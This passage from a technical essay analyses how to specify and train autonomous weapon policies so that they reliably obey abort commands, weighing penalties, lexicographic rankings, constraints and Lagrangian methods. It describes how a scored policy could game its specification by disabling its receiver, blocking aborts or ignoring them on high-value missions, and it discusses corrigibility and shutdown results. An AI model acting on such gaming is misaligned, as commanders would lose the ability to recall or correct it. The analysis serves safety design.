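v₁ < v₂, or v₁ = v₂ and m₁ > m₂

When a weapon has just received a valid abort in time to obey it, obeying gives v = 0 and m = 0, while ignoring it gives v = 1 and m = sM. Obeying ranks higher for any value of M, so the designer does not need to set a penalty or cap mission values.

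The detection rate q still matters. If the scoring program detects even a small fraction of ignored aborts, obeying ranks above ignoring. But suppose one policy violates the requirement on 1 per cent of flights, in a way the program always detects, and another violates it on 5 per cent of flights, in a way the program detects only one time in ten. The recorded violation rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so the second policy ranks first despite violating the requirement more often.

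### Whether a strict ranking is coherent

By the standard test, preferences are coherent if they satisfy four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms concern preferences between gambles, which assign probabilities to outcomes.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if a first gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
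- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.

A finite penalty satisfies continuity. Suppose that completing a mission without an abort is worth 200, flying home is worth 0 and ignoring an abort is worth −100. Flying home is then as good as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of completing the mission and a two-in-three chance of ignoring an abort. If the penalty is a million, the two options are equally good when the chance of ignoring an abort is about one in 5,000. Under any finite penalty, therefore, some risk of disobedience is worth taking for the mission.

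Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. In 1954, Melvin Hausner generalised this result by dropping the continuity axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate his theorem that preferences satisfying the other three axioms amount to maximising the expected value of an ordered list of one or more numbers, compared lexicographically.

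A strict ranking therefore meets every condition of coherence except continuity, and it is debatable whether rationality requires continuity. Smith points out in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that many people would never risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, whatever the odds.

Hausner's theorem also shows that a designer can add any multiple of the first score to the second without changing the ranking. Deducting 100 points or a million from the mission score for each violation would give the same ranking, because the mission score matters only between policies with the same risk.

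No scoring system that gives each policy a single number can reproduce this ranking if both risk and mission reward can vary continuously. Each level of risk would need its own interval of scores to rank the mission rewards possible at that risk, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contained. But there are only as many fractions as whole numbers, and a continuous range of risk has more levels than there are whole numbers. A large finite penalty can reproduce the ranking only in narrower cases, such as a choice among finitely many policies.

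### Treating a violation as infinitely bad

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if there is one kind of unsafe outcome, o†, that satisfies an axiom they call Safety First. For all safe gambles p and q, and every ε above zero,

ε o† + (1 − ε) p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". For the weapon, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation, combined with the best possible mission, is worse than the most disappointing flight without one.

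This ranking breaks continuity. If one safe flight is better than another, adding any chance of o† above zero to the better flight makes it worse than the other. At zero chance it is still better, so no probability of o† makes the two equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for choices among safe outcomes, so the mission reward can remain an ordinary number.

A safe outcome with mission reward u then has the utility (0, u), and an unsafe one has (−1, 0). A flight with a 1 per cent risk and a mission reward of 80 if all goes well has an expected utility of (−0.01, 79.2). For a sequence of events, if event e brings reward r(e) and the rest of the flight has utility (u₁, u₂), the whole has utility

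(u₁, (1 + u₁) r(e) + γ(e) u₂)

where γ(e) is the discount after that event. If the weapon earns 50 points for a first target and then faces a 10 per cent risk of a violation, those 50 points count as 45, because a flight that ends in a violation keeps none of its earlier reward.

In a worked example, an agent has four steps to move through a small map. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10 per cent chance of an unsafe outcome, and grey states give rewards. From green, the best policy goes left because it is safer, even though the high rewards are on the right. From red, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right to collect more reward. An agent that tracked only the probability of safety could not choose between the two directions from red, and one that tracked only reward would go the wrong way from green.

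In this model, nothing that happens after an unsafe event changes the weapon's utility. Suppose a recalled weapon misses its time limit by one second. Its utility is (−1, 0) whether it turns back late or strikes the target, so the reward gives it no reason to turn back. A designer could avoid this by making the loss on the first score smaller for a late return than for a strike.

### Five ordered rewards for a corrigible agent

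Nayebi (2025) argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that a single reward cannot make an agent reliably accept correction. To pass the paper's test, an agent must meet five criteria from Soares and colleagues: it shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, does not cause the button to be pressed, builds only subagents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

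Nayebi's impossibility result is that no single reward function meets all five criteria throughout a class of problems with three features. In these problems, a shutdown action leads to a reward of zero forever, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and some states that people consider catastrophic give a positive reward.

In the proof, an agent in a catastrophic state gets some reward for continuing one more step and none for shutting down, so it continues. Tampering yields more reward than any honest behaviour, so the agent tampers whenever it can. Finally, Nayebi adds a highly rewarding state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic one, so the best policy goes through the catastrophic state.

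Much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. The result assumes that shutdown always gives zero reward, so it does not cover designs that reward the agent for shutting down, as utility indifference does. It also assumes that the agent values rewards it gets by tampering as much as genuine ones. A frozen weapon policy receives no rewards in flight, so it could learn to tamper only if tampering was possible in the training simulator and increased its reward there.

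Nayebi's alternative has five separate rewards, called heads, in this order: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task. Nayebi describes them as lexicographic, but combines them in a weighted sum:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights fall from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough for the safety heads to dominate. This agent also maximises a single number, so doing so does not by itself make corrigibility impossible. Nayebi proves that the weighted sum works in a game with no tampering action. If the game had one that yielded more than twice the highest possible U, the argument against a single reward would apply to the weighted sum too.

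The gaps also depend on B, the largest size the task reward can have. One condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

With α₅ = 1, B = 200 and a smallest possible side-effect score of 0.1, Nayebi's conditions require α₄ to exceed 4,000 and α₁ to exceed about 6,200. If planners then add a target worth 20,000, these thresholds rise to 400,000 and about 620,000. A true lexicographic ranking would need no recalculation.

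The top-ranked reward head gives +1 when the agent waits for human approval and −1 when it acts alone or switches itself off. A weapon built this way would request approval before every action, so it would need a working link throughout the flight, which is much more demanding than being able to receive a recall.

For tasks with many steps, Nayebi's theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2γB_max / (1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight cannot meet this condition when γ is 0.5 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. In fact, no choice of weights meets the condition as written unless γ is below 1/9, because the margin for side effects is at most α₄ and B_max is more than 4α₄. Pope and colleagues trained their simulated pilot with γ = 0.99, well above that limit.

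Nayebi bounds a learned system's probability of failure in terms of how far its learned rewards are from the true ones and how far its policy is from the best one. The theorems require a limit on the largest error over every possible history, although the summary of the results mentions mean-squared error, which is an average. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about an abort that arrives during an unusual manoeuvre. The proofs don't show that training will keep the largest error small. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* offers no training method either, and describes lexicographic optimisation as still challenging.

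### A weapon that never launches

Under a strict ranking, any reduction in the risk of violating an abort outweighs any amount of mission value. A policy with a violation risk of one in a billion and an average mission reward of 1 ranks above a policy with a risk of two in a billion and a reward of 1,000. Every real flight carries some risk of a failed recall, if only from a broken receiver. Refusing to launch carries none, so it ranks above every mission, as it can with an infinite penalty. If people make the launch decision, the highest-ranked policy may be to disarm the weapon immediately after take-off.

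The same reasoning applies to doubtful messages. Ignoring a burst of radio noise carries a tiny risk of ignoring a genuine abort, so the weapon must treat the noise as an abort. An enemy could therefore stop the weapon by transmitting noise, without forging an abort message.

The ranking can favour making the weapon impossible to recall. Suppose the specification counts only aborts that the weapon receives, and a mechanical fault stops it from obeying one in a million of them. A weapon with a disabled receiver gets no aborts, so its recorded risk is zero, and disabling the receiver ranks above every policy that leaves it working. With a finite penalty, the weapon would gain only a little by avoiding that risk, but under a strict ranking no loss of mission value can outweigh the gain. The first score must therefore also count any interference with aborts.

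Measurement error also makes strict ranking difficult. If two policies have true risks of 1.00 and 1.05 violations per 10,000 flights, a million simulated flights of each will produce about 100 and 105 violations. Each count varies randomly by about 10, which can easily reverse their order. Chance then largely determines which policy ranks first, even if one is far better at the mission. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody should trade off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

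### Absolute rules under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have argued about the same difficulty. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people unless someone shoots him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Someone who believes that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong has to decide how sure of the skier's guilt they must be before shooting.

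Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory in which one consideration always outweighs another. He considers and rejects three answers. If the absolute rule applies at any risk above zero, it forbids almost everything. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it hardly ever applies, and a valuable enough mission could justify a 99 per cent chance of ignoring an abort. The third answer is to apply the rule only above some threshold of risk and let other considerations count below it.

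Huemer objects to a threshold because acceptable risks add up to unacceptable ones. Suppose the limit is one violation in 10,000 flights, and each flight carries half that risk. Every flight is acceptable on its own, but 20,000 flights have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. Huemer's example is a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, it will still almost certainly punish an innocent person.

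One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system for a large society, and that the proof needed in one trial would depend on what happened in others. These problems are serious for a moral principle but less so for an engineering specification. A designer can allow a 1 per cent chance of any violation over 10,000 flights, which means a risk of about one in a million per flight. If commanders double the number of flights, they have to halve the risk per flight to stay within that limit.

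Aboodi and colleagues (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by basing the rule on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, the risk to any one person is what counts, so many small risks to different people need not add up. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war in several ways, under a limit of 10 per cent on the risk to any innocent person. The limit forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, but it allows destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, because each inhabitant faces only a 10 per cent risk. A specification for weapons should therefore limit the total risk as well as the risk to each person.

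Another reply is to make the rule about intentions, since people may be certain of what they intend even when they are unsure what will happen. For a weapon, this means counting a violation only when the policy chooses "continue" after the software has accepted an abort. Many policies can then have a violation probability of exactly zero, and they are ranked by mission reward. Huemer objects that someone who intends to harm a particular person may still be unsure whether that person is innocent. Similarly, the software may receive a message that is only probably genuine, so the specification still has to state how much evidence is enough to accept it as an abort.

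Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. For a weapon, this is a finite penalty, which a valuable enough mission can outweigh.

### Ignoring very small risks

Smith keeps the strict ranking but ignores sufficiently small risks, an idea he credits to Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018). His example is a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If avoiding a death has strict priority over relieving headaches, a one in 100 million chance of a fatal accident is enough to forbid the drive. Ignoring risks below one in 50 million makes the drive permissible.

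Smith warns that such a threshold can leave nothing to base a decision on. If one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned and the threshold is slightly above one in ten million, the risk of picking the poisoned pill is small enough to ignore. But so is the chance of picking any other particular pill, so if each pill is listed as a separate outcome, every outcome is ignored. Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that would be abnormal rather than merely improbable.

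*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) also discusses how thresholds depend on how one divides outcomes, and how people can manipulate them. A weapon developer could list receiver faults, blocked signals and software errors as separate risks, each below the threshold. A designer can prevent this by applying the threshold to the combined probability of every kind of violation.

### What slack allows back in

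In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published a planning algorithm that allows slack, a margin by which a policy may fall short of the best possible result on the first score. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, the proof that the algorithm settles on an answer assumes that each objective has some slack.

In the earlier comparison of four policies, the ridge route had an average mission reward of 64 and no missed aborts, while the valley route had a reward of 69 and a 1 per cent chance of missing an abort. The ridge route ranks first with no slack, but with a slack of 1 per cent both routes pass the first test and the valley route wins on mission reward. The slack also means that a tiny risk of missing an abort no longer keeps the weapon on the ground. A flight with a risk of one in a million now passes the same test as staying on the ground, and wins because it has a mission reward.

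Within the slack, however, the mission has absolute priority over the abort. If the valley route scored 64.001 instead of 69, the weapon would still choose it, accepting a 1 per cent risk of a missed abort for a thousandth of a point. A finite penalty of 1 would have prevented that. Slack limits the extra risk, while a penalty lowers the score as the risk rises. A designer can combine them by deducting a penalty from the mission score for risks within the slack.

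The designer also has to say what the slack is measured from. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a violation | Average mission reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 per cent | 60 |
| B | 0.8 per cent | 70 |
| C | 1.6 per cent | 80 |

If software compares policies A, B and C in pairs and treats risk differences of up to 1 per cent as ties, B beats A and C beats B, but A beats C. This breaks transitivity, so no policy is best. The software can avoid the cycle by considering only policies whose risk is within 1 per cent of the lowest available, but then its choice between B and C depends on whether A is available. When A is available, only A and B are within the limit, so B wins. When A is unavailable, the lowest risk is 0.8 per cent, so C is within the limit and wins.

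A fixed threshold avoids both problems. The designer treats all risks up to, say, one in 10,000 as equal, ranks policies above that level by risk, and uses the mission reward only to break ties. Adding or removing a policy then doesn't change how the others compare.

Slack can also accumulate during a flight. If the software allows an extra risk of 0.01 per cent at each of 1,000 decisions, the total extra risk can reach about 9.5 per cent, so the limit has to cover the whole flight.

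People trade off missions against compliance when they choose the limit, but they do this in the specification, before any mission begins. If a target's value later increases, the weapon can end up using all the risk it is allowed, but the increase cannot raise the limit.

### Limiting risk and forbidding acts

Unlike a ranking, a constraint only separates what is permitted from what is not. A constrained Markov decision process maximises the mission reward while keeping an expected quantity, such as the number of violations, under a limit. Below the limit, reducing the risk further has no value. If no policy meets the limit, the problem has no solution, whereas under a strict ranking, the policy with the lowest risk is still the best one.

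A constraint can also forbid an act without limiting the probability of a result. For example, the designer could forbid the weapon from continuing its mission after it receives a valid abort. Smith notes a similar disagreement in ethics, where some hold that a duty can restrict what we do even when breaking it would produce a better total outcome.

The four rules choose differently between the ridge and valley routes:

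| Rule | Choice | Average mission reward | Chance of missing an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Ridge | 64 | 0 |
| Ranking with a slack of 1 per cent | Valley | 69 | 1 per cent |
| Limit of 0.5 per cent on the average risk | Each route half the time | 66.5 | 0.5 per cent |
| Ban on ignoring received aborts | Valley | 69 | 1 per cent |

The best policy under the limit on average risk chooses a route at random. Shakerinava and colleagues identify this as a basic difference between the two approaches. A constrained problem may require random choices, and its best policy may depend on how often the system starts in each state. They attribute this to the fact that a constraint violates the independence axiom as well as the continuity axiom.

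The constraint violates independence because the weapon's right route on a clear day depends on how often bad weather grounds it. With a limit of 0.5 per cent and no random choices, the valley route is too risky if the weapon flies every day. If bad weather grounds the weapon on half of all days, the valley route's risk averaged over all days falls to 0.5 per cent. The constraint then permits the valley route, which earns more reward than the ridge route.

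Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with a lexicographic reward, some policy that makes no random choices is best from every starting state. Their theorem assumes that both scores have a discount below 1, so it does not directly cover their two-number reward, whose safety score has no discount. Adding a discount would distort the ranking, because at γ = 0.99 a violation sure to happen in 500 steps would count for less than a 1 per cent risk of one now. For a flight with a fixed maximum number of steps, the designer can leave the safety score undiscounted and work backwards from the last step, provided the policy can observe how many steps remain.

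The ban on ignoring received aborts doesn't paralyze the weapon, because the weapon can obey it perfectly by turning back whenever it receives one. But the weapon can still gain by blocking aborts, so the specification needs its separate rule against blocking them.

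## Training a policy to hold the priority

A penalty or a strict ranking determines which policy is best, but a developer still has to find that policy by training a neural network on simulated or recorded flights. The developer can subtract a fixed penalty, let the training algorithm adjust the penalty during training, or train the policy on compliance first and the mission second.

Researchers have tried all of these methods on simulated robots and cars that must avoid falls, collisions or high speeds. None of the experiments described here involves a weapon policy or a recall command, so they are only indirect evidence about aborts.

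### A fixed penalty

In training with a fixed penalty P, the agent flies simulated missions in batches. After each batch, the training algorithm deducts P from the reward for each ignored abort, updates the network's value estimates, and shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

An agent that learns this way has to ignore some aborts before it can learn to obey them. Thomas and colleagues reduced the number of real mistakes by also training networks to predict the next state. Their algorithm starts from states the agent has visited, simulates the next ten steps with these networks, and penalises any failure they predict. This helps most when a robot learns on real hardware. When a weapon is trained in a simulator, the aborts it ignores there harm nobody, so the important measure is how often the policy ignores aborts once it is frozen.

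### A penalty that training adjusts

Instead of choosing P, the designer can choose a limit d on the average number of violations per flight and let the algorithm find the penalty. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

J − λ(C − d)

where J is the average mission reward and C is the average number of violations per flight. λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm updates after each batch of flights:

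new λ = old λ + α(C − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size α determines how fast the multiplier λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". λ rises while violations exceed the limit and can fall once the policy keeps them below it.

Each update may raise λ, but λ stays finite throughout training. At any given value of λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the algorithm maximises J − λC, the same score as with a fixed penalty of P = λ. If λ is 100, ignoring an abort scores higher than obeying it on any mission worth more than 125, as before.

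Engineers would have to recalculate a fixed penalty when mission rewards change, but the multiplier λ adjusts during training. If they double every mission reward and retrain the policy, λ rises to roughly twice its old value. The frozen policy no longer contains a multiplier, so λ cannot adjust when planners enter a more valuable target after training.

The earlier comparison of routes shows how λ changes. The valley route earns 5 points more than the obedient ridge policy and has a 1 per cent chance of missing an abort. Ignoring every abort earns 16 points more than the ridge policy and causes a violation on 20 per cent of flights. Suppose d is 0.5 per cent, α is 100, and training always finds the best policy for the current λ.

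λ starts at 0, so the policy ignores every abort, and each update raises λ by 100 × (0.20 − 0.005) = 19.5. After three updates λ is 58.5, which is enough to make the valley route the best choice. Violations are now only half a percentage point above the limit, so each update adds just 0.5, and λ needs almost 900 more updates to pass 500. The ridge route then becomes the best choice, violations drop to zero, and λ begins to fall. From then on the policy keeps switching between the two routes.

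The best policy under this limit uses each route half the time. But the developer freezes the policy at a single moment, and depending on when that is, the frozen policy misses the abort on 1 per cent of flights or on none.

Real training has similar problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ is a running sum of past excesses over the limit, so it reacts late when the policy changes, then overshoots and oscillates. An earlier remedy also makes λ depend on the current excess and how fast that excess is changing, but Zhang and colleagues find this remedy very sensitive to its settings. Their method estimates the disturbances that push violations up or down and corrects for them. It also starts with a loose limit, near the current number of violations, and tightens it gradually.

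### What a limit on average violations permits

A limit of 0.5 per cent permits violations on 50 of every 10,000 flights. Whether that is strict depends on how often commanders order aborts. If they abort one flight in 1,000, a policy that ignores every abort commits violations on only 0.1 per cent of flights, which is within the limit. The designer should therefore limit the share of aborts that the weapon ignores, not the share of flights with a violation.

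This still leaves the policy free to choose which aborts to ignore. Suppose 1 per cent of missions are worth 10,000 points and the rest 100, and aborts are equally likely on both. With s = 0.8, ignoring an abort gains 8,000 points on a valuable mission and 80 on an ordinary one. If the limit allows the weapon to ignore 2 per cent of aborts, the best policy ignores every abort on the valuable missions and uses the rest of its allowance on ordinary ones. An assessor who saw only the average would find 98 per cent compliance.

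As with a fixed penalty, violations that the scoring program misses do not count. If it misses half of them, a recorded violation rate of 2 per cent means that the policy ignores 4 per cent of aborts.

If d is set to zero, the multiplier never falls, and it keeps rising as long as the program records violations. But it rises most slowly when violations are rare, which is also when the penalty has to be largest. If the valley route's risk is 0.01 per cent, λ must exceed 50,000 to make the ridge route better. With α = 100, each update adds only 0.01, so this would take about five million updates. A larger α would speed this up, but would also make λ jump sharply whenever a batch contained a violation.

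Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so that good behaviour in one state cannot offset violations in another. For a weapon, the state could include the mission's value, which would prevent the policy from concentrating its violations on valuable targets. There are too many states to list the multipliers in a table, so a neural network has to estimate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillations worse. The network can also assign high penalties to safe states that resemble dangerous ones. The paper proposes a more stable way to train such a network, partly by adding a penalty that responds immediately to violations.

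### Learning two scores in order

A lexicographic algorithm keeps the compliance score and the mission score separate during training. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed two versions in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

One version extends Q-learning by keeping a separate table of values for each score. To choose an action, the agent first discards every action whose compliance value is more than a tolerance τ below the best. It then picks the remaining action with the highest mission value. When it updates the mission values, it estimates future mission reward using only next actions that pass the same compliance test.

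The tolerance is necessary because estimated values almost never tie. Suppose a weapon must choose between three routes:

| Route | True chance of a violation | Estimated chance | Average mission reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0 | 0.04 per cent | 64 |
| Coast | 0 | 0.02 per cent | 56 |
| Valley | 1 per cent | 0.96 per cent | 69 |

With no tolerance, the weapon takes the coastal route because of a meaningless difference in the estimates, and loses 8 points of mission reward. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, it keeps both the ridge and coastal routes as options and correctly picks the ridge. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the valley route also passes the test, and the weapon picks it. The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the errors in the estimates but smaller than any difference in risk that matters.

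Skalse and colleagues prove that this version eventually learns the best policy if, among other things, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. Read literally, that condition rules out ties, so only one action would ever pass the compliance test and the mission score would never affect the choice. The sensible reading is the smallest difference above zero. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong and that nobody can generally know the right value of τ in advance.

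They also give a weaker guarantee that holds for any tolerance τ. In the long run, the policy's compliance score falls short of the best possible by at most τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points could raise the discounted chance of a violation by as much as 10 percentage points. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 percentage points, τ could be no more than 0.001 percentage points, which is probably far smaller than the errors in a neural network's estimates.

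The other version trains a network that outputs actions directly. It first improves compliance until progress stops and records the level reached. It then improves the mission reward while requiring compliance to stay within τ of that level. In practice, both stages run together, with the mission stage learning more slowly. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement, so each update follows a weighted sum of compliance and mission reward. This version of lexicographic training therefore also uses a finite penalty at every step.

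Unlike an ordinary multiplier method, the algorithm bases its limit on what training has achieved rather than on a number the designer chose. This is useful if nobody knows what level of compliance is possible. But if training gets stuck at a policy that ignores 3 per cent of aborts, the algorithm keeps 3 per cent as its limit while it works on the mission.

### Violations during training

Experiments on safe learning often count the mistakes an agent makes while it learns. Thomas and colleagues did this with four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to do so without touching the ground with its head. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have rewarded safety indirectly. They averaged their method's results over five runs and compared them with those of five other methods designed to avoid or discourage failures,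 including a Lagrangian method, and with those of the same algorithm without a penalty.

Their method earned rewards similar to or higher than those of the safe-learning methods that do not predict future states, with a fraction of the violations. Only their method had the predictive networks, so its advantage over the Lagrangian method does not show that a fixed penalty is better than an adjustable one. A fairer comparison is with the version without a penalty, which learned about as quickly but had more violations.

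When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty by hand, raising it led to far fewer violations, but the robots took longer to learn to move. All these counts are totals over training, so a method that makes few mistakes early on can have a low total even if its final policy still lets the robot fall occasionally.

Zhang and colleagues also focus on training. On tasks from OmniSafe, a software package for comparing safe-learning methods, they report that in the best cases their multiplier cut the rate of violations by 74 per cent, the size of violations by 89 per cent and average costs by 67 per cent. They count a violation only when the average cost exceeds its limit, so an agent can sometimes do the forbidden thing and still have no violations.

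### Violations by the trained policy

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested how policies behave once training has converged. They modified a task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. In their version, the first collision ended the run and gave a reward of −1. They trained each method ten times.

They compared their new algorithm with three existing ones: TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores constraints; TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier; and Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to keep each update within a limit on expected cost. For both constrained methods, they set the limit to zero, the best setting they found. All three existing algorithms earned high rewards but kept colliding relatively often, apparently because they took short, risky paths to the goal. The new algorithm, TRPO with a penalty that the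 agent estimated from the range of returns it had seen, collided far less often. It earned less reward but still learned to reach the goal.

This is good evidence that a limit of zero in the specification does not produce zero violations in the policy, but weaker evidence for penalties in general. The task ended at the first collision, which suits the penalty method because Nangue Tasse and colleagues designed it only for failures that end the task. A weapon that ignores an abort can keep flying, so the simulator would have to end the flight when the weapon ignored the abort.

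Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic algorithms with three constrained methods, running each ten times on three tasks. In the easiest task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and incurred a cost if the cart left a safe region. The lexicographic algorithms all learned fairly safe policies, and the one based on Q-learning earned about as much reward as algorithms that ignored safety. The two that trained a policy directly were more cautious and earned less.

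The second task was a grid with unsafe squares, where each move had a one-in-ten chance of going in a random direction. The lexicographic Q-learning algorithm was the safest method but never earned any reward. The other two lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward.

The third task is the most worrying for abort compliance. The agent had to drive a car through a busy junction, with a cost of 1 for each collision and a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. Every algorithm ended up with about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random. Their rewards still went up, because they learned to reach the destination more often.

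Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since the agent at least improves on its second objective when the first is too difficult. The same failure would be dangerous in a weapon, because training that could not teach the weapon to obey aborts would still teach it to complete its missions. A developer who saw the mission score rising might think training was going well.

### Learning from recorded data

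*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies lexicographic training to cases where developers cannot let an agent experiment, even in a simulator, and have to train it on records of earlier behaviour. The algorithm first trains a network to reduce the expected cost, then retrains the same network to increase the reward, with a Lagrange multiplier to stop the cost from rising again. In both phases, the policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

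They tested it against five other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, using 250 test runs of the trained policies for each task. They divided each cost by its limit, so a cost below 1 counts as safe. Averaging the results for the individual tasks gives:

| Method | Tasks with a cost below the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 12 of 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
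| FISOR | 12 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | 9 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CPQ | 7 of 12 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| COptiDICE | 4 of 12 | 0.52 | 2.45 |

(The averages that Yang and colleagues print for BC-Safe's cost do not match its results on the individual tasks.)

LexiSafe has the highest reward of the methods that met every limit, but its average cost is nine times FISOR's, so a strict ranking by average cost would put FISOR first. Yang and colleagues treat every cost below the limit as equally good, so their method is a ranking with a threshold. This is reasonable for a robot whose speed should stay moderate, but for aborts it means the algorithm uses much of its permitted disobedience to gain mission reward.

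Yang and colleagues also compared ordered training with fixed penalties in a driving simulator. The ordered version reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then increased the reward. When they reversed the order of the two safety costs, it followed the new order. The fixed-penalty version subtracted a weighted sum of crashes and speeding from the reward. They kept the weight on speeding at 1 and tried weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes. None of these weights met the limits reliably, and raising the weight did not consistently reduce crashes.

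This is consistent with the theorems showing that a large enough finite penalty exists, because those theorems describe the best policy for a reward. Here the algorithm could use only recorded data to estimate what would happen if it drove differently, and giving a bad estimate more weight does not make it more accurate. The test also covers only one driving environment and one training algorithm.

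Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the cost only for the policy at the end of the safety phase. For the final policy, they assume that the second phase preserves what the network learned in the first, and they support this assumption with experiments. Anyone who cites the bound for a finished system would therefore need separate evidence that training for reward had not undone the safety training.

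By 2026, the better methods can often keep the average cost of a simulated task below a chosen limit, but they are less reliable at keeping it there throughout training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, from May, still calls unstable multipliers a widely recognised problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August, warns that policies violate their constraints when the multiplier reacts too slowly. A commander wants the weapon to obey the next recall, which is a much stronger requirement than keeping an average below a limit.

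### Too few aborts to learn from

A policy can learn to obey aborts only from flights that contain them. If commanders abort one flight in 1,000, records of 100,000 flights contain about 100 aborts. An abort might arrive under many combinations of distance, weather, target and damage, and most of those combinations will have no example in the records.

In its proof, *LexiSafe* measures this problem with a coverage factor, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded policy did. The error bound grows with the square root of this factor. If the new policy obeys aborts in some situation 100 times as often as the records show, the bound is at least ten times as large as with perfect coverage. If the records contain no obeyed abort in that situation, the factor is infinite and the proof gives no bound. Yang and colleagues list the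 need for enough examples of safe behaviour as a limitation of their method.

The designer can add as many aborts as they want in a simulator, but doing so changes what the policy learns about the mission. On the earlier mission worth 100, an obedient weapon gained 16 points on average by blocking aborts. If the designer adds aborts to half of all training flights, that gain rises to 40, and the penalty for interfering with aborts has to rise with it. The designer also has to vary when the extra aborts arrive. If they always come in the first minute, the network isn't trained to respond to one in the third.

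### Penalties that are too large to learn from

The large penalties that small risks require are rare in training, as the valley route showed, and they also make values hard to estimate. With a risk of 0.01 per cent and a P of 50,000, the expected penalty is 5 points. But the average penalty in a batch of 1,000 such flights is usually 0, and it jumps to 50 if one flight ends in a violation. The network's estimate of the penalty therefore swings between too low and too high.

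A large penalty can also stop the agent from trying the mission before it has learned to obey. Imagine a half-trained policy that completes 80 per cent of its missions if it carries on, but obeys only half of its aborts. With missions worth 100 and aborts on one flight in five, its average score when P is 1,000 is

0.8 × 80 + 0.1 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −28

Refusing to launch scores 0, so the next updates push the policy towards staying on the ground. If it stops launching, it stops receiving aborts and never learns to obey one in flight. With P = 100, the average score would be 62, and the policy would keep flying and learning. A designer could therefore start with a small penalty and raise it as compliance improves. Zhang and colleagues follow the same idea when they gradually tighten their limit.

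In a small grid with one lava square, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties made Q-learning converge more slowly, while small ones produced policies that ended up in the lava. Thomas and colleagues found that their algorithm did worse when it assumed the worst case, and they suspect this was because the agent became too cautious to explore.

### Small errors near a tie

A small error in the reward can change a policy completely when two actions have nearly equal values. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this effect. If the reward for each step is wrong by at most ε, the value of an action under the best policy is wrong by at most ε / (1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. Values therefore change smoothly with the reward, but the choice of action switches abruptly when one value overtakes another.

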